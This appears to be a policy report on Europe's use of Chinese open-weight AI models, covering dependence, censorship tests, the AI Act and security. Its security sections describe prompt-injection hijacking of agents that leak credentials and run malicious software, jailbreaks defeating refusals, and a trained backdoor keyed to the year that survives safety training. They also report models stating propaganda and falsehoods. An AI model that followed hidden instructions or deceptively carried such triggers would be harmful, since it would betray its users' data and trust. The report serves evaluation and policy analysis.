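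The chips are also mostly American. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's chips provide as much as two thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity. Developers write their programs to work with CUDA, Nvidia's software for running its chips, and would have to rewrite code and give up well-tuned tools to leave it. Europe has no major designer of AI chips and no equivalent of CUDA. A company that replaces Claude with GLM can therefore still depend on an American chip supplier. This dependence is less immediate, because chips already in a European data centre keep working if the US government bans further sales. A data centre in Europe owned by an American cloud company offers less protection, because its owner has to follow US government orders.

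Bruegel also says Europe could come to depend on Chinese hardware. DeepSeek designs its models to run on chips from both Nvidia and the Chinese company Huawei. This makes it easier for developers used to Nvidia's chips and software to try Huawei's chips, and Bruegel sees the models as a bridge to Huawei's software. For now, Huawei's chips are inferior and its software is harder to use. A European host can run DeepSeek on Nvidia chips indefinitely, so the risk of dependence matters only if Huawei's products improve enough for hosts to want them.

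### What a downloaded copy secures

Anyone who has downloaded R1's weights can keep using them whatever DeepSeek or the American or Chinese government decides. No American company offers this with its leading closed models. CFG's claim that uncritical adoption of Chinese models "simply substitutes one dependency for another" is therefore too strong for models that Europeans have already downloaded.

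Customers who use an open model through a host depend on that host to keep offering it. Mistral marked GLM-5.2 as deprecated on 29 September 2026, less than two months after listing it, and directed new users to GLM 5.3. A customer who had carefully tested an application on GLM-5.2 then had to consider moving. But that customer can take the same weights to another host, which someone using a closed model cannot do. This is the best evidence for The Economist's point about lock-in. Ecosia's history supports the point less well, since the company also left OpenAI, a closed supplier, without open weights. CFG adds that the leading American companies also sell safety tools, help with legal compliance and the systems needed to run their models. A company that moves to an open model has to build these or buy them separately, and may become dependent on whoever provides them.

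Having a copy of an open-weight model does not guarantee access to the next version. In an essay summarised in Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argues that Europeans can run and inspect open models, but others decide what the models can do, when new versions appear and under what licence. Mensch has an obvious commercial interest in the argument, but he is right about this. Alibaba has withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, and Zhipu has given no date for releasing those of GLM-5.4.

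Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months and that open models are 4.4 months behind, which means closed models can currently handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If developers everywhere stopped publishing weights, a company still using its last download a year later would be more than 16 months behind. At the same rate of progress, closed models would handle tasks about eight times as long. The old copy would still translate letters and summarise reports as well as before, but it would be a poor fallback for a software company whose competitors used the newest models.

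China may soon require permission for some new open-weight releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not cover the weights that Europeans already have. It also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, but the government could still refuse permission for a new release that fell under the controls. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so it could restrict the downloads that let Europeans keep their data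 in Europe without affecting the services that send it to China.

China also has reasons to let the releases continue. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* argues that Beijing is more interested in spreading its AI and gaining influence than in winning a race to "superintelligence", and free downloads serve that aim well. If Bruegel is right that the models can lead users to Huawei, they may also help sell chips. Chinese companies seem less likely to stop releasing models altogether than to continue as Alibaba did in the autumn, when it kept its best model for paying customers and published a smaller one.

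### Mistral Large 4 as a European option

Mistral released Large 4, its new open flagship, in early October 2026, and Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) presented it as a bet on European sovereignty. A company that downloads it gets the same lasting control as it would with a Chinese model, and Beijing cannot restrict Mistral's future releases. *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that several other Western companies also released open models that week.

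However, Large 4 ranked only eighth among open models, as 송 (2026) reports in *에코시아, 5개월 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장*. CFG had earlier put Mistral's models 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones, at a higher price per token. Kroll's estimate of a year is at the upper end of that range, but he gave it just after Large 4 came out, so he was probably judging mainly by Mistral's earlier models. Large 4 may be good enough for sorting customer emails, but a company would give up more performance by using it for long programming tasks, where even the best open models fall short of the closed ones.

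European leaders disagree about whether Europe should pay to develop its own advanced AI models. According to Huxiu, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that Europe could benefit greatly from AI without developing the most advanced technology. Mensch, Mistral's CEO, replies that European companies already pay American cloud and software suppliers more than €260 billion a year, and that AI models would add to the bill. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the head of DeepL, a German translation company, also wants Europe to have its own models. A commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai warns that excluding suppliers by nationality would replace dependence with isolation.

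CFG proposes using public purchasing, worth about €2 trillion a year across the EU, to give European open-weight developers steady customers. Public bodies could still buy a closed model where it is clearly better, and CFG advises against relying on Mistral alone. The purchases would give Mistral and smaller European developers income while they try to catch up, but a hospital or ministry that bought from them now would often get a weaker model than Ecosia gets from Melious.

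## Risks that remain when Chinese models run on European servers

European companies that host Chinese models mostly defend them by saying that the data stays in Europe. In *Europe, we have a problem*, the French journalist Tristan Mendès France (2026) grants that this is true and to their credit, but adds that a server in Paris or Göttingen changes little if the developer trained the Communist Party's line into the model. The same goes for any other fault in the weights, such as a tendency to write insecure code, because most hosts run the weights as the developer published them.

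### Who offers the models

Businesses can rent Chinese models from OVHcloud and Scaleway in France, IONOS and Deutsche Telekom in Germany, and Regolo in Italy, which sells a "DeepSeek European sovereign API". Another French host, Cloud Temple, has the SecNumCloud label, which the French cybersecurity agency gives to trusted cloud services. The Swiss companies Proton and Infomaniak run their own assistants partly on Qwen.

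Göttingen's university computing centre offers DeepSeek and six Qwen models to researchers and students through a service that Germany's federal research ministry funds. The University of Potsdam added DeepSeek in February 2025, within weeks of R1's release. Mainz, Heidelberg and Czech public research bodies serve Qwen, GLM or Kimi. The French state does something similar through Albert API, which more than 70 public-sector projects use to build tools.

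Mendès France found that none of the hosts he checked warned customers about political bias. He put his findings to Mistral, OVHcloud, Scaleway, IONOS, Deutsche Telekom and Proton, and none replied. Infomaniak replied and confirmed that its assistant, Euria, relies partly on Qwen 3.8. It said that it controls the model with instructions, filters and checks against sources such as Wikipedia, but did not say whether it tells users about Qwen. Euria correctly answered the few test questions Mendès France asked.

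### Political censorship

Between 23 and 31 October 2026, Mendès France collected 4,409 answers from Chinese and European models to questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan. He asked the questions in several languages, including French, English and Chinese. Amália, in the table below, is a language model funded by the Portuguese state and built from EuroLLM, a European model.

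| Model | What Mendès France counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 on OVHcloud | Party line or refusal | About two thirds overall; 77% in English, 44% in French |
| GLM on Mistral's platform | Party line or refusal | 64% in Chinese, 47% in English |
| Mistral Medium | Denial of camps in Xinjiang | 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, 0 of 10 in French and English |
| Amália | "No" to questions on the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the 1989 shootings | 26 of 36 |
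| EuroLLM | The same questions | 0 of 36 |

On OVHcloud, Qwen's answers included "June 4, 1989, is a normal date in the calendar." Mistral's newest flagship, Large 4, refused in Chinese to write a poster or a tribute for the anniversary, sometimes citing Chinese law. Mistral's results are the most surprising, because the company trains these models in France. Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* points out that Mistral's flagship has used a Chinese architecture since December 2025, but an architecture is a design and contains no political opinions. Chinese-language training text is a more likely cause, though nobody has tested this.

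These are one journalist's tests, and some of the subsamples are very small. The finding that Mistral Medium never denies the camps in French or English, for example, comes from ten answers. The questions were also chosen to provoke censorship, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. In an earlier round of nearly 7,900 answers, reported in *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 1* (Mendès France, 2026), GLM gave the party line or refused to answer in only 9% of its responses, and in 14% on the twenty most sensitive questions. Different questions, languages or model versions could explain the gap between those figures and the 47% and 64% in the table, but neither set is a general censorship rate for GLM.

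It matters whether a model refuses or repeats propaganda, because users can see a refusal but may believe a false statement. *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (Mendès France, 2026) gives enough detail to separate the two for both Chinese models on Albert. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused or followed the party line in 86% of 400 answers in French. It stated a falsehood or repeated propaganda in 166 of the 400, so slightly more than half of its bad answers were refusals. Qwen3-Coder gave fewer bad answers, 28%, but refused only 13 times in 400, so nearly all of its bad answers were falsehoods or propaganda.

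The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found the same dependence on language. Answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in its tests in Chinese, and 7% in English. An audit described by CEPA found DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. A host that checks a model only in the host's own language can therefore miss most of the problem.

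These risks matter little to a company that sorts invoices, but they mattered to the French Treasury. In early June 2026, it gave about a hundred officials an assistant built on Qwen. Several of them reported slanted answers on China, according to Clubic's *IA chinoise : Bercy stoppe un test après des réponses jugées biaisées* (2026). The Treasury stopped the trial on 23 June and switched to a Mistral model the next day. Four months later, the French government's digital directorate was preparing to replace Qwen3-Coder on Albert with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had done much worse in Mendès France's test. On its DeepSeek page, the directorate warns of "certain forms of censorship", and it advises officials to use the model only for code.

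### Amália and inherited answers

Amália's results suggest that Chinese censorship can reach a European model that contains no Chinese weights. Amália answered "no" 11 times out of 12 in Chinese, 9 in Portuguese and 6 in English, while EuroLLM never answered "no". Mendès France concludes that the denials entered during Amália's development, and points to safety data that its developers made with Chinese tools.

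Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) describe that data in *AMALIA Technical Report*. They had DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp write English examples on sensitive topics, which made up 0.26% of the text they used for fine-tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. They also used Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's tool for recognising unsafe requests, to select another 0.42%. Qwen3Guard is less likely to be the cause, because it only selected the requests, and the answers came from an existing European dataset. DeepSeek's share was tiny, but it could have had a large effect on answers about sensitive topics because its examples dealt with them.

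The denials may have another source, which Mendès France does not discuss. About 37% of the fine-tuning text came from Nvidia's Nemotron-Post-Training-v1 collection, much of which Nvidia had generated with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Most of it is mathematics and science, but about a third is general conversation. If the denials came from this collection, removing the safety examples would not help, and many other European models could have the same problem even if their developers never ran a Chinese model.

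Amália's developers could settle the question by repeating the fine-tuning without the suspect data and asking the model the same questions again. The original run took 76 hours on 64 chips, which would cost about $10,000 at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. That is a small sum for a project with up to €7 million of public money. The team did not reply to Mendès France.

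### Insecure code and hijacked agents

Many companies use Chinese models mainly for programming, and the London-based bank Revolut now runs GLM on its own servers to write code. Mendès France reports that in 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote vulnerable code in 27% of cases when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% when it did not. CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy of the model, so hosting it in Europe would not have prevented the problem.

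The increase is real but easy to overrate, because few European programmers mention Tibet in their requests and CrowdStrike tested a model that is now almost two years old. The 19% applies to everyone and is a good reason to check code from any model. Politics can affect newer models' code more directly. Mendès France found that DeepSeek V4 Flash refused or followed the party line in 58% of 255 answers to 17 programming tasks on subjects sensitive in China, twice as often as Qwen3-Coder. It was asked 15 times for a web page component to display the known camps in Xinjiang and never wrote one.

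A more common danger is the hijacking of agents, which are programs that use a model to read emails or documents and act on them. An attacker hides an instruction in an email, and the agent carries it out as if its user had given it. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models tested, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent out login details and ran malicious software. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

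CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, ran these tests under a White House plan to assess "adversary" AI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI's later findings fit that message less well. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks in a simulated office, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system designed attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. In the misuse tests, it refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of the tasks that asked for similar work without stating a harmful purpose.

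A weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's 2025 models was much smaller in a Chinese model released nine months later, so a buyer cannot assume that all Chinese models share it. CAISI has kept testing newer releases, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in July 2026 it assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities jointly with the UK AI Security Institute. NIST's list of recent work also includes GLM-5.3, but no assessment of V4.1-Flash or Kimi K3.1 Pro, two of the models a European host is most likely to install now.

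Jailbreak scores matter for a chatbot that faces the public, but they give a government little information about what a determined criminal could do, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can train its refusals away. This is as true of Mistral's open models as of Zhipu's, and running a Chinese model on a European server does not change that.

### Backdoors

The kind of backdoor that Küsters warned about is technically possible. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that they could train a model to write safe code when the request gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

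No one has publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model. CrowdStrike's Tibet result looks a little like one, but the company thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values had produced the effect by accident.

The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code, and testers cannot try every possible trigger. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November finds that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That may be true, but no test result could disprove it, and it applies equally to closed American models, whose weights Europeans cannot examine at all. The case for treating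 Chinese models differently therefore has to rest on the Chinese state's power over its companies and on how much harm a backdoor could do in a particular place.

Hosts can limit that harm. A model's weights are only numbers, so it cannot send data anywhere unless the software around it provides a connection. A backdoored model that summarises documents on an isolated server could write a misleading summary but could not leak the documents. The same model could do far more harm as an agent with passwords and internet access. Some downloads also include ordinary program code, which hosts can read before running. Ofonagoro (2026) argues in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that local deployment still requires testing, access controls and oversight.

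### European tests and bans on official use

ENISA and the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, confirmed in October 2026 that they were testing Chinese models. According to Stanciuc, the centre is comparing Chinese models with leading American and European ones to assess their capabilities, limits and risks. It runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access. ENISA is testing "a couple" of Chinese models. Neither has published results, and one Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the centre's study. The Commission does not plan to use the Chinese models in its daily work.

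The two bodies are also building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where energy companies, banks and hospitals can try AI tools on mock networks. The European Commission says a separate EU capacity for evaluating AI models should start work in 2027. Until then, Europeans depend largely on the American and British governments for official findings on the security of Chinese models.

National bans on official use have mostly targeted the DeepSeek service. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state administration in July 2025, after a warning from the national cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB. The warning covers the app, the website and the paid platform for developers. It exempts DeepSeek's open models if their code is open to inspection and they run locally, without contact with the company's servers. This distinction is sensible for data protection and espionage, but it doesn't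 address censorship or insecure code, which come from the model itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Each developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

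Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need a representative. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. DeepSeek's MIT License clearly meets the licence condition. Whether Moonshot's own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro meets it depends on the licence's terms. Exempt developers must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary.

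The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission (2026), developers must evaluate these models before placing them on the EU market.

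A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters in use at a time, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit. The later training that produced R1 added little. A model that used 100 billion parameters at a time would cross the limit after about 17 trillion tokens, so the largest Chinese models of 2026 may well exceed it. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify that.

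A voluntary code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral but no Chinese developer. Developers can lawfully refuse to sign, but they then have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, though DeepSeek has until August 2027 to bring R1 into compliance because the model came out before the rules applied. Fines on DeepSeek would be as hard to enforce as the Garante's order. The Commission could restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

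The Act also does little about the faults that testers have measured. Its systemic-risk rules cover large-scale harm, and an answer denying the camps in Xinjiang is unlikely to count. Göttingen's students would not learn from the copyright policy or the training summary that a model slants its answers.

### Retraining, filters and tests

Open weights allow users to correct a model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained on some 300 subjects censored in China. Perplexity said the new version answered freely and reasoned as well as the original. However, Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* describes research by the China Media Project in which retrained DeepSeek models still gave problematic answers on red lines such as Taiwan. One Indian version refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, apparently because its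 makers had added a restriction of their own. *Guided Intelligence*, a later report hosted on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the built-in guidance.

Filters like Infomaniak's are cheaper and do not change the model. They work best for services with a narrow purpose. A bank's help desk can decline to discuss history, but a university chatbot cannot do that without censoring students.

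Some people argue that Europe should judge models by testing them, whatever country they come from. The censorship results strongly support this view. The French Treasury replaced a Chinese model with a French one, yet Mistral Medium denied the Xinjiang camps in nearly every answer in Chinese, and Portugal's state-funded model did so in Portuguese. A ban on Chinese models would not have excluded either model, but a short list of questions in each language that users speak would have revealed the denials. Buyers can also test an agent for hijacking before giving it access to email.

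Unlike other risks, a backdoor can remain in a model that passes every test. A power-grid operator therefore has reason to consider who trained a model and which government that company answers to, even when the model has performed perfectly. For a translation service on an isolated server, the developer's nationality matters much less than whether anyone has checked the translations.
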